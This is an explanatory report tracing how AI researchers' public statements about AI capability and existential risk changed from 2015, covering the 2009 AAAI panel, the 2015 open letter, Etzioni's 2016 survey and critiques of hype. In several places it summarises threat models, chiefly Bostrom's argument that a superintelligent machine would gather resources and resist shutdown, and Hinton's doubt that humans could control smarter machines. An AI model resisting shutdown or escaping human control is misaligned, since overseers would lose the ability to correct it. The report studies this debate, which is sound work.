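# How Machine Learning Researchers Changed What They Told the Public About AI Capability and Danger, 2015 to 2025

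## The questions, the speakers and the years before 2015

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs build predictive models from data instead of following rules that a person wrote for each case. Its most successful form, deep learning, uses neural networks. These are layers of simple units, loosely inspired by the brain, whose connections adjust as the network works through examples. Deep learning has produced nearly all the AI advances that have made the news since about 2010, and journalists and legislators now ask the people who build these systems what the technology will do next.

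Those people have changed what they tell the public. Around 2015, the researchers the press quoted most often said that machines smarter than humans were too far off to worry about. By 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists best known for deep learning, were warning of human extinction, while the third, Yann LeCun, was not. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for the means to slow AI development. "Public message" here means what a researcher says to a general audience, which may differ from what they believe or tell colleagues.

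Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can do. Definitions vary, so two researchers who disagree about whether AGI is near may only be defining it differently. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a disaster from which humanity recovers does not count, however many people it kills. Hype means public claims about AI that go beyond what the evidence supports. Critics have used the word for predictions of doom as readily as for optimistic ones. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper on how language-technology researchers should talk to journalists, defines a related term, "AI bubble", as public interest that exceeds AI's capabilities and cannot last.

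### Three questions in one

Public debate about AI conflated three questions: how capable AI will become and when, how dangerous it would then be, and what people should do about it now. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. One researcher may expect AGI within ten years and think it harmless, while another may expect it in a century and still want to start on safety today, because the safety problem could take more than a century to solve.

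The objections collected in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) from people who reject the worry mix claims about capability, danger and priorities. "Superintelligence is impossible" is about capability, "we can always just turn it off" is about danger, and "something else is more important" is about priorities. One frequent objection combines a forecast, that superintelligence is hundreds or thousands of years away, with the advice that working on its safety is therefore a waste of effort. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who takes the risk very seriously, replies that safety methods may take even longer to develop than superintelligence, and that the chance of an early arrival is above zero. In both replies he leaves the forecast unchallenged and disputes that the advice follows from it.

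LeCun's early remarks have the same two parts. While running Facebook's AI laboratory, he called questions about the "singularity" (the point at which machines outthink people and begin to improve themselves) "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". When asked to clarify, he added that even a very unlikely and very distant AI uprising deserved thought and precautionary measures, much as bioethics panels had preceded the wide use of genetic engineering. A reader who saw only the first remark would have taken it as an answer to all three questions. Both remarks appear in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a May 2015 blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who concluded that skeptics and believers differed about when to start preparing but hardly at all about when human-level AI would arrive. That seems to understate their disagreement a little. Alexander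 himself granted that they seriously disagreed over whether AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react, which is a dispute about how AI will develop as well as about when to start safety work.

### Who counts as a practitioner

In this report, practitioners are people who publish AI research and technical staff who build the systems. The term excludes philosophers, investors and physicists, however well they know the subject, so it leaves out three of the most outspoken figures of 2014: the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Company heads count only when they speak as technical founders, as Shane Legg of the AI company DeepMind does.

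People fought over this line because much of the public argument depended on it. An article in *Popular Science* that Alexander quotes assured readers that "genuine A.I. researchers", who struggle to make systems work at all, did not fear superintelligence. Another contrasted Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and Baidu, with Musk and Hawking, whom it described as unfamiliar with current technology. Alexander responded by citing researchers too. He listed only senior ones with strong statements on record, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, and complained that the press kept going back to the same few skeptics.

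Yampolskiy argues that most AI researchers are "wrong experts" because knowing how to build AI doesn't qualify them to judge its safety, just as knowing about cement doesn't tell anyone where to put the emergency exits. He adds that their careers, funding and stock options depend on unobstructed development. These objections have some merit, but, as Alexander pointed out in the comments under his own post, anyone who discounts insiders as biased and outsiders as uninformed has nobody left to trust.

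### Early warnings and AI winters

The first warnings came from founders of computing. In 1951 Alan Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people kept it subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he said they should feel "greatly humbled". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the passage, in which Turing speaks of a "new danger".

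Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), developed this worry in more detail. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) begins with checkers programs that reviewed past games and adjusted their own strategy. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener argued that a machine could be dangerous without being more intelligent than its makers. If it acted faster than they could work out what it was doing, their criticism would arrive too late. In his example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production. Wiener warned that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had "better be quite sure that the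 purpose put into the machine" is what they really want. He reported that friends expected master-level chess in 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a forecast of his own.

In 1965, I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, argued that a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good wrote that the first machine to surpass people in this way would be the last invention they need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to control it. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes that proviso, but Alexander's post, which argues for taking the risk seriously, ends its quotation just before it.

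Working researchers, meanwhile, had learned from their own history to be careful with promises. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) recounts some of the earlier ones. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected a computer based on the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how few problems perceptrons could solve, and in 1973 James Lighthill told the British government that "in no part of the field" had discoveries produced the major impact that researchers had promised. Funding fell sharply in Britain and the United States during what became the first AI winter, a period when the field lost money and prestige after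 failing to meet expectations. The second came in the late 1980s. Companies had bought expert systems, programs built from rules written by specialists, but these failed in situations the rules did not cover.

Some researchers had warned of that winter. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference panel at which Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which, five years on, the big government programs collapse, every startup fails, and everybody hurriedly renames their research. He thought it unlikely, and wanted the field to prevent it by "disciplining ourselves and educating the public". Roger Schank, also of Yale, recalled that a colleague had told him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had replied that he could do the things he promised in ten years. "I haven't done them," he admitted on the panel. The winter arrived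 about when McDermott's worst case had put it. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Many people in machine learning took care to distinguish their field from AI.

Mitch Waldrop, a reporter for *Science*, gave the same panel advice that went beyond modesty. Public fears of computers were as strong as public hopes, he said, and researchers should "get out in front of this Frankenstein issue" and take a position as a community. He had in mind fears of surveillance, unemployment and helplessness, and did not mention extinction. Instead, researchers kept the habit of lowering expectations. "Hype killed AI four times in the last five decades," LeCun wrote in 2013. A warning about superintelligence is awkward to hear for someone with that habit, because it presupposes that AI will succeed on a scale the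 field had twice been humiliated for promising.

### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The field once tried to settle on a common answer. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American scholarly society for AI, convened a panel of leading researchers to discuss the technology's long-term future. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" of public anxieties. Horvitz told The New York Times, in *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), that he had acted because technologists were spreading ideas that reminded him of the Rapture, and "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement". The panel had three groups, which covered long-term concerns, shorter-term challenges, and ethics and law. It met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists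 had debated the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975.

The closest thing the field had to an official public message before 2015 was *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report by the panel's two chairs. They described "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term concerns suggested that scientists tell the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turn attention to shorter-term problems. Its members also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was.

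There was some dissent from the overall view. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity, reports that David McAllester told the blogger the singularity would definitely happen eventually and could come in the next couple of decades. According to Alexander, McAllester chaired the work on long-term control. The *Times* ran a headline about scientists worrying that machines would outsmart people, but its article reported that they generally discounted centralized superintelligence and were more concerned with criminals, autonomous weapons and jobs. The public could have come away with any of three impressions of the same meeting.

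### From deep learning to "Superintelligence"

The panel was calm partly because AI was advancing slowly. Its chairs wrote that AI scientists themselves found the pace "somewhat disappointing". That changed in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes a neural network with 60 million adjustable parameters that learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million examples. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 17.0 percent of test images, a considerably lower error rate than that of any earlier system. That November, in *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, Markoff (2012) quoted LeCun calling such jumps in accuracy "very rare indeed". Hinton said that the method needed only bigger and faster computers and that "there's no looking back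 now". Markoff reminded readers of the earlier AI winters. The excitement he reported was about pictures, speech and drug molecules, and nobody he quoted brought up human-level AI.

Within a couple of years some researchers had drawn larger conclusions. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides looking back on the panel "5 years later", Selman recalled that the warnings of 2009 had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Now he saw a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers". His main reason was that machine perception had begun to work after more than fifty years, which gave older planning and reasoning methods the input they needed, since they had assumed that a machine could see and hear. He noted that the field had not predicted this and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. More of them now thought human-level AI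 was approaching, but they had reached no consensus on what to do about it. This is one well-placed observer's impression, with no count behind it, but Selman separated the question of what AI could do from the question of how to respond, which others merged.

The warnings that reached the general public in 2014 came mostly from people outside AI research. In May, Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might be the last. Their article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, ran in The Independent under a headline that named only Hawking, though Russell was the only AI researcher of the four. That summer Bostrom, of Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a superintelligent machine could have almost any goal, that most goals would give it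 reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, and that people therefore need to work out how to control such a machine before they build one. Brundage (2015), who reviewed the book for the journal *Futures*, found it clearer and more rigorous than any earlier work on the subject. In October Musk compared work on AI to summoning a demon. The following May, after an open letter had raised the subject within the field, Markoff (2015), in *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away*, still attributed the alarm to Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates.

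### How a field's message can shift

A field's public message can shift from reassurance to alarm because researchers change their minds, because they start saying publicly what they already thought, or because different people get heard. There were signs of each before 2015. Selman described researchers changing their minds. Alexander quotes Russell as saying that senior people who had never shown concern in public were "privately thinking" that the issue was very serious. The *Independent* ran a warning by an AI researcher and three physicists under a headline that attributed it to Hawking alone.

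These are hard to tell apart. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and 30 are worried, but only 10 of them admit it in public, while the other 90 researchers offer reassurance. A reporter who picks names at random gets one worried quotation in ten. Newspaper readers would see that share double whether ten unworried researchers became worried and said so, ten who were already worried began to admit it, or reporters started calling the ten outspoken ones a little more than twice as often as anybody else.

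Comparing one person's dated statements over several years helps show whether researchers changed what they said or reporters only began calling different researchers. Such statements are much less useful for telling whether a researcher formed a new belief or began to admit an old one, because a researcher who hid a worry and one who had none leave the same public record. Private letters can help, and so can the researcher's own later account, though people tend to tell flattering stories about when and why they changed their minds.

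Anonymous surveys can distinguish a change in researchers' beliefs from a change in candor or press habits, which the public record cannot, because anonymity removes most of the risk of being candid. In the invented field, a survey would count 40 worried researchers if minds had changed and 30 if only candor or press habits had. This works only if the people who answer resemble those who don't, and Alexander conceded that researchers who take human-level AI seriously may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. In a fast-growing field, a repeated survey also reaches a different population each time, so the average can move even if nobody has changed their mind. Media studies count whom journalists quote and how often, so they provide direct evidence of who gets heard but no evidence of what researchers privately believe.

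Each test also has to be applied separately to capability, danger and action, since a researcher may start to expect a capability decades sooner and still see no reason for alarm. The three kinds of change also soon affect one another. When one famous scientist changes his mind in public, colleagues who had kept silent can speak with less risk, and reporters have a new person to call.

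## 2015 and 2016: reassurance, and a dispute over what experts thought

In early 2015, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, were obvious choices for a reporter who wanted a practitioner's response to the warnings from Musk and Hawking. They told the public not to worry about superintelligence. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) relied on LeCun, Bengio and the founders of a startup, and described them as the people most likely to know whether it was time to panic. The researchers gave different reasons for their reassurance, and some were better than others.

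### The reasons for calm

In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he saw no "realistic path" from the software he worked on to software that might "turn evil". He argued that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, and gave translation as an example. Programs had by then processed nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than a person could read in a lifetime, but they still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He said evil AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years, but he didn't know. In the best-known line of the period, he said he didn't work on preventing it for the same reason he didn't work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars", because such work would not be productive yet. The interviewer had asked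 whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years, and remarked that Ng hadn't answered.

In that interview Ng was explaining how he spent his own time, but a year later he made the comparison about everyone. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he told a San Francisco conference in March 2016, the week Google's AlphaGo program began beating a champion at Go. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, adds that Ng did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. Ng was far more concerned about jobs, which he expected AI to replace within a couple of years, and he suggested paying people to study.

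LeCun agreed that intelligent machines were "clearly a matter of time", as he told Piatetsky (2014) in *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun*, but he disputed common expectations of how soon they would arrive and how they would behave. In an interview excerpted in Rough Type's *Brains, real and metaphorical*, he pointed out that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks a lot like an exponential, so progress that seems explosive will probably run into a physical, economic or social limit and level off. He also repeated his warning that hype had brought on AI's winters. In Business Insider's *Here's what Facebook's artificial intelligence expert thinks about the technology's future*, he said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation and no desire to dominate unless engineers built those in, and he couldn't see why anyone would. He thought that an AI companion like the one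 in the film *Her* was "decades away". That is much sooner than Ng's hundreds of years, but the press used both men as evidence that there was nothing to worry about.

Etzioni's main objection was that the dystopian picture of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". He made this argument in a December 2014 essay, which the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes at length. He thought a smart program would no more start acting for its own purposes than a calculator would start making its own calculations. He added that programs could not yet pass a fourth-grade science test, and that people could lose potentially life-saving advances if "unjustified fears" led them to constrain AI. Making this case was to some extent his job, since Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen had formed the institute in 2014 partly to counter messages that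 AI could menace the human race, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*.

Etzioni and LeCun had a good answer to films in which a machine wakes up and decides to get rid of people, but it is a weaker answer to Bostrom. He thought that a machine would resist being turned off, even without a built-in survival instinct, because staying on would help it reach the goal people had given it. The calculator comparison works better for programs that only answer questions, which roughly describes most commercial AI in 2015. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Bostrom wasn't sure that even these programs would stay safe once they became clever enough.

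### The open letter of January 2015

LeCun, Bengio and Etzioni had also signed an open letter about making AI safe. The letter came out of a closed-door meeting in Puerto Rico at the start of 2015, which Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit less than a year old, held for AI researchers, legal scholars and people who worked on AI safety. Tegmark told The New Yorker that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks so that nobody got into a fistfight. The institute published the short letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

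The signatories observed that AI research was progressing steadily and that its effect on society would probably grow. They recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They attached a document with examples of such research in economics, law, philosophy, computer security and formal methods (mathematical proof that a program behaves as its designers specified). They wrote that researchers could start on some of it at once. A month later, Ng said that he did not know how to work productively on evil AI.

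The names of LeCun, Hinton and Bengio appear together near the top of the list of signatories. Etzioni, Horvitz, the founders of DeepMind, Bostrom, Musk and Hawking also signed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded a research institute on the dangers of superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute does not list Ng among the prominent signatories. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time *AI Magazine* printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) that winter.

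The text is mild enough that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it, from researchers who feared the end of humanity to those who feared faulty software in cars. It does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction", give a date for human-level AI, propose slowing research or call for regulation. Its strongest phrase about danger is "potential pitfalls". The signatures are good evidence that many researchers wanted somebody to study how to make AI do what people intend, but they are no evidence of how likely or how near any signatory thought a disaster was.

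Some reporters treated the letter as an alarm anyway. In *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing AI* on 15 January, malachiorion (2015), a user of the technology site Slashdot, accused the press of getting it wrong "on purpose".

### Two lists of experts

In May 2015 the argument moved to what experts believed. Ramez Naam, a technologist who had managed AI researchers, noted in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers. He quoted four people who were: Etzioni, LeCun, Ng and Michael Littman of Brown University. Polhemus (2015) reports in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science* that Littman had written in January that a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people is "purely science fiction". In the passage Naam quoted, Littman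 did worry that in the near future trading algorithms might crash the economy or power grids might overreact and cut off electricity.

Scott Alexander answered on Slate Star Codex with a counter-list of ten living researchers, plus Turing and Good. Shane Legg of DeepMind had predicted human-level AI for the mid-2020s. Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), had told an audience that there was a significant chance of it within their lifetimes and that the machines "will not be under our control". The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to surpass people by 2050, and welcomed them as humanity's heirs. He qualified for a list about risk despite this optimism because Alexander included anyone who had made strong statements about a near-term singularity "and/or" extreme risk, a criterion that again failed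 to separate capability from danger.

The two lists, one of four names and the other of ten, can't show what share of a field of thousands was worried. Naam and Alexander both chose people for their views, and neither list includes Hinton or Bengio.

Alexander himself thought that competing lists gave a false picture. He wrote that skeptics kept making two points, that AI was nowhere near human level and had no obvious path there, and that anyone who demanded a ban on AI research was an idiot. He agreed with both and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. By his account, skeptics were content for a few bright people to begin preliminary work as long as nobody panicked, and believers asked for about the same. His strongest example was Horvitz, whom newspapers profiled as a voice of calm but who had said on National Public Radio that the stakes were high enough to justify time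 and effort even if the chance was small. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, endorsed Alexander's reading on behalf of the Future of Life Institute and summarized it as "hype is bad and research into potential risks is good".

### How far the agreement went

Researchers' statements over the following months mostly support Alexander on what to do, but less so on danger.

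Tom Dietterich, then president of AAAI, and Horvitz, a former president, published something close to an official position for the field. An early version, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), appeared in January, and *Communications of the ACM* published a fuller one, *Rise of Concerns About AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), in October. They thought that an intelligence explosion contradicted what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how much computation a problem requires, whatever program is used. But they granted that nobody had explored the possibility formally and in depth, and that programs that redesign themselves might still make significant jumps. They urged colleagues to concentrate on five nearer risks: bugs, cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally, confused handovers between machines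 and people, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They also wanted deeper study of whether superintelligence, or anything else, could lead to "even temporary losses of control".

Their example of taking orders too literally was a self-driving car that drives at 125 miles an hour because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible. They wrote that many of the stories about runaway superintelligence are variations on this theme. Their point was very close to what Wiener had said about the bottle factory in 1960, and far from Etzioni's calculator. Readers could still take the article as reassurance. A user of the forum LessWrong introduced it as "downplaying AI existential risks" and quoted the January version, in which the car went at 300 miles an hour. Other users objected to the post's title, which is now *(misleading title removed)*.

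In December Ng, LeCun, Legg and Dietterich shared a panel at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Conn (2015) reports in *The AI Wars* that Ng changed his Mars comparison and now likened concern about human-level AI to worry about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri. Both he and LeCun thought that another AI winter might come first. Legg called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized" and wanted technical, social and legal preparation to begin early. Ng said he was glad that other people studied the ethics of AI, though he didn't want to spend his own time on it. He did raise the alarm about unemployment, while LeCun recalled that the world had got over the steam engine. Conn concluded that the participants disagreed mostly about when to start work on safety, and hardly at all about whether anyone should. Conn was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had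 good reason to welcome such agreement, but Ng's own words support the conclusion.

LeCun also told the symposium that AI systems "won't have the drives that make humans do bad things to each other". Hinton was much more pessimistic. After giving the keynote at a Royal Society meeting in London, he talked to Bostrom in front of a writer for The New Yorker. Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". He said he was in "the camp that is hopeless", and when Bostrom asked what he meant, he replied that political systems would use AI to terrorize people. He said he could give the usual arguments for doing the research, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". When the writer asked whether people could control such an AI, Hinton compared this to a child controlling its parents, and said that less intelligent things did not have "a good track record" of controlling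 more intelligent ones.

These remarks were made at the end of a conference and appeared deep inside a very long article about somebody else, so few members of the public are likely to have read them. But they show that two men who had signed the same letter, and who both thought human-level AI was decades away, held nearly opposite views of the danger. Alexander's description of the two camps doesn't account for this. The remarks also show that Hinton's relative calm depended on when he expected human-level AI to arrive. If he came to expect it much sooner, his public message could change a great deal even if he didn't change his mind about what it might do.

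Bengio was also reassured by the state of the technology. When Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked about AI that improves itself until nobody can control it, Bengio answered that this was "not how AI is built these days". He said programs learned slowly, from millions of examples, and only in very specialized ways. They were "still so stupid" that he used to think the field should call itself artificial stupidity. He worried more about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. The editors of *MIT Technology Review* introduced the interview by claiming that people who fear dangerously intelligent machines "are misunderstanding the state of computer science". Bengio was more careful, and said it was still "absolutely" important to think about the eventual consequences.

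### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni then tried to settle what experts thought by asking them. In March 2016 AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers whom the society honors for significant and sustained contributions. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. There was one question. Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked the Fellows when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty of them replied, or 41 percent:

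| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

He published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, and the headline was that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He had asked the respondents when they expected superintelligence, not whether they considered it a threat. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and so counted 92.5 percent of them as unworried.

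That inference fails because only the 20 Fellows who answered "never" gave an answer that ruled out danger from superintelligence. A Fellow who expected it in 2045 and was frightened would have chosen "more than 25 years", as would a Fellow who expected it in 2500 and was unconcerned. A Fellow who thought a date after 2041 more likely, but saw a 20 percent chance of superintelligence by then, would also have chosen that answer, and could reasonably worry about a 20 percent chance of something that might end humanity.

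Stuart Russell was one of the 54. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (Dafoe and Russell, 2016). They pointed out that Etzioni's reasoning implied that neither Russell nor Bostrom considered superintelligent AI a threat, when both did. Bostrom had written that his case did not depend on a breakthrough being near, and he thought the dates in his own expert surveys were, if anything, too early. His survey with Vincent Müller had also asked how harmful human-level AI might be, which Etzioni's had not. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of the highly cited researchers who responded gave at least a 15 percent chance that it would turn out bad on balance or catastrophic. They added that Etzioni's headline could as well have been that 75 percent of experts think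 superintelligent AI is inevitable.

Dafoe and Russell also argued that AI's risks deserve attention even if they are distant, since most people would not ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change merely because they lie more than 25 years ahead. Etzioni had complained that gloomy predictions leave out AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that an engineer can study nuclear meltdowns without forgetting the benefits of cheap electricity. They also told a story that Russell often used with colleagues. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story is a good reason not to treat an eminent scientist's "never" as final, but it doesn't show how often such surprises happen. AI researchers had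 also made the opposite mistake of predicting advances too soon, as in Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1960.

Etzioni replied briefly and graciously on 2 November. He apologized for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data, which his article had offered. He did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "not a threat". The article later carried a milder title, *Most Experts Say AI Isn't as Much of a Threat as You Might Think*, though its web address kept the old wording.

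Etzioni's data did contradict any impression from the news that superintelligence was about to arrive, since only six of 80 senior researchers expected it within 25 years. His own view was similar. He had told The New Yorker, "Show me the evidence," after conceding that the field would one day have to face Bostrom's questions. He also told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" on a scale of 50 or 100 years. The original headline overstated his view as well as the other researchers'.

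### The Stanford report of 2016

Also in September 2016, a panel of 17 researchers that included Etzioni produced the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project meant to assess the field periodically for a century. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), the panel "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had developed machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own.

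According to AI100's *2016 Report*, the project's standing committee asked the panel to consider how AI would affect a typical North American city by 2030. The panel chose eight areas of life, including transportation, education, policing and entertainment. The word "imminent" in its finding about threats should be read with that period of about fifteen years in mind, and the finding is compatible with almost any opinion about the rest of the century. Digital Trends kept some of this time limit in its headline, *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*.

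In a news story that the site gotcha! reposted, Russell agreed with the panel that there was no imminent threat, but questioned whether its report was too rosy. Tegmark said in the same story that the panel might have been too hasty in dismissing the risk of unforeseen technological shifts. Hinton, who expected nothing before 2070, could have endorsed the panel's sentence and remained just as pessimistic.

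## 2017 to 2021: warnings against hype and attention to present harms

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook's AI laboratory described chatbots that could negotiate with each other to divide a few books, hats and balls, which each chatbot valued differently. The chatbots first learned from negotiations between people, then practiced with each other. They were rewarded for good deals but not for grammar, so their English decayed into lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". The researchers wanted bots that could talk to people, so they changed the training. By the end of July newspapers were reporting that Facebook had shut down an AI that had invented its own language. Dhruv Batra, who had worked on the project, called such coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible".

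Later that year LeCun complained about "complete misrepresentation" of AI in the press, though he was glad that fewer articles now came with a picture of the Terminator. The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* connected his complaint with the chatbot story. In 2015 LeCun and others had told people not to fear superintelligence. Over the next few years this advice broadened into a general warning against hype, which some researchers directed at their own colleagues.

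### The case against hype

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory and a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, blamed what he called "hysteria" about AI on bad habits of prediction. In an essay that September, Brooks (2017) listed seven. One is to mistake a machine's performance at a task for general competence. A person who can tell that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also tell you whether a Frisbee is edible, but the image-labeling programs of 2017 could only produce the label. Another is to assume that exponential growth will continue. The memory of a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256, because buyers stopped wanting more once a device could hold their whole music collection.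 Brooks saw no steady process behind progress in AI. He described deep learning as "an isolated event", thirty years in the making, and argued that no law determines when the next one will come.

Brooks also thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal would understand the trouble it was causing. Bostrom had already answered that a machine may understand what people want and have no reason to care. Brooks's better argument was that dangerous machines would not arrive by surprise. He expected "the really grumpy machines" to come first, then belligerent ones, then murderous ones, which would give people time to adjust. This is reassuring as long as people take the early machines seriously.

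Some of Brooks's claims about capability soon became outdated. He wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and that image labelers had no chance of answering the questions about Frisbees. Both statements were accurate at the time, but language models had made them obsolete within about six years. He was also right that machine learning needed special preparation for every new problem, which stopped being true even sooner. His view that machines spread slowly through the physical world has held up better. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from July 2026, he found no plausible demonstration of a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, which he had said not to expect in use before 2028. He is judging his own predictions, though, and he admits to some "hemming and hawing" over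 achievements that seem to have come earlier than he predicted.

François Chollet, a Google engineer who had written a popular deep learning library, argued against I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion in an essay of November 2017. The essay first circulated under a title that called such an explosion impossible. It later had a milder title, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, which the Lifeboat Foundation's copy uses. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary in which Chollet holds that intelligence is "situational". A brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and the environment is now the bottleneck, so a better brain alone would gain little. He added that self-improving systems already exist and do not explode. Science is one example, since scientists use their discoveries to build better instruments. Yet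 by his reckoning it advances at a roughly steady rate despite an enormous growth in the number of scientists, because each discovery makes the next one harder.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for his Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He pointed out that programs had just improved at Go with impressive speed without redesigning themselves. Chollet had mocked the belief that intelligence gives its holders almost supernatural power over their surroundings, but Yudkowsky thought this was a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human. Chollet's bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt that a machine could go from human level to godlike in a weekend, but a much weaker reason to think that machines will never greatly surpass people, since steady progress could also get them there.

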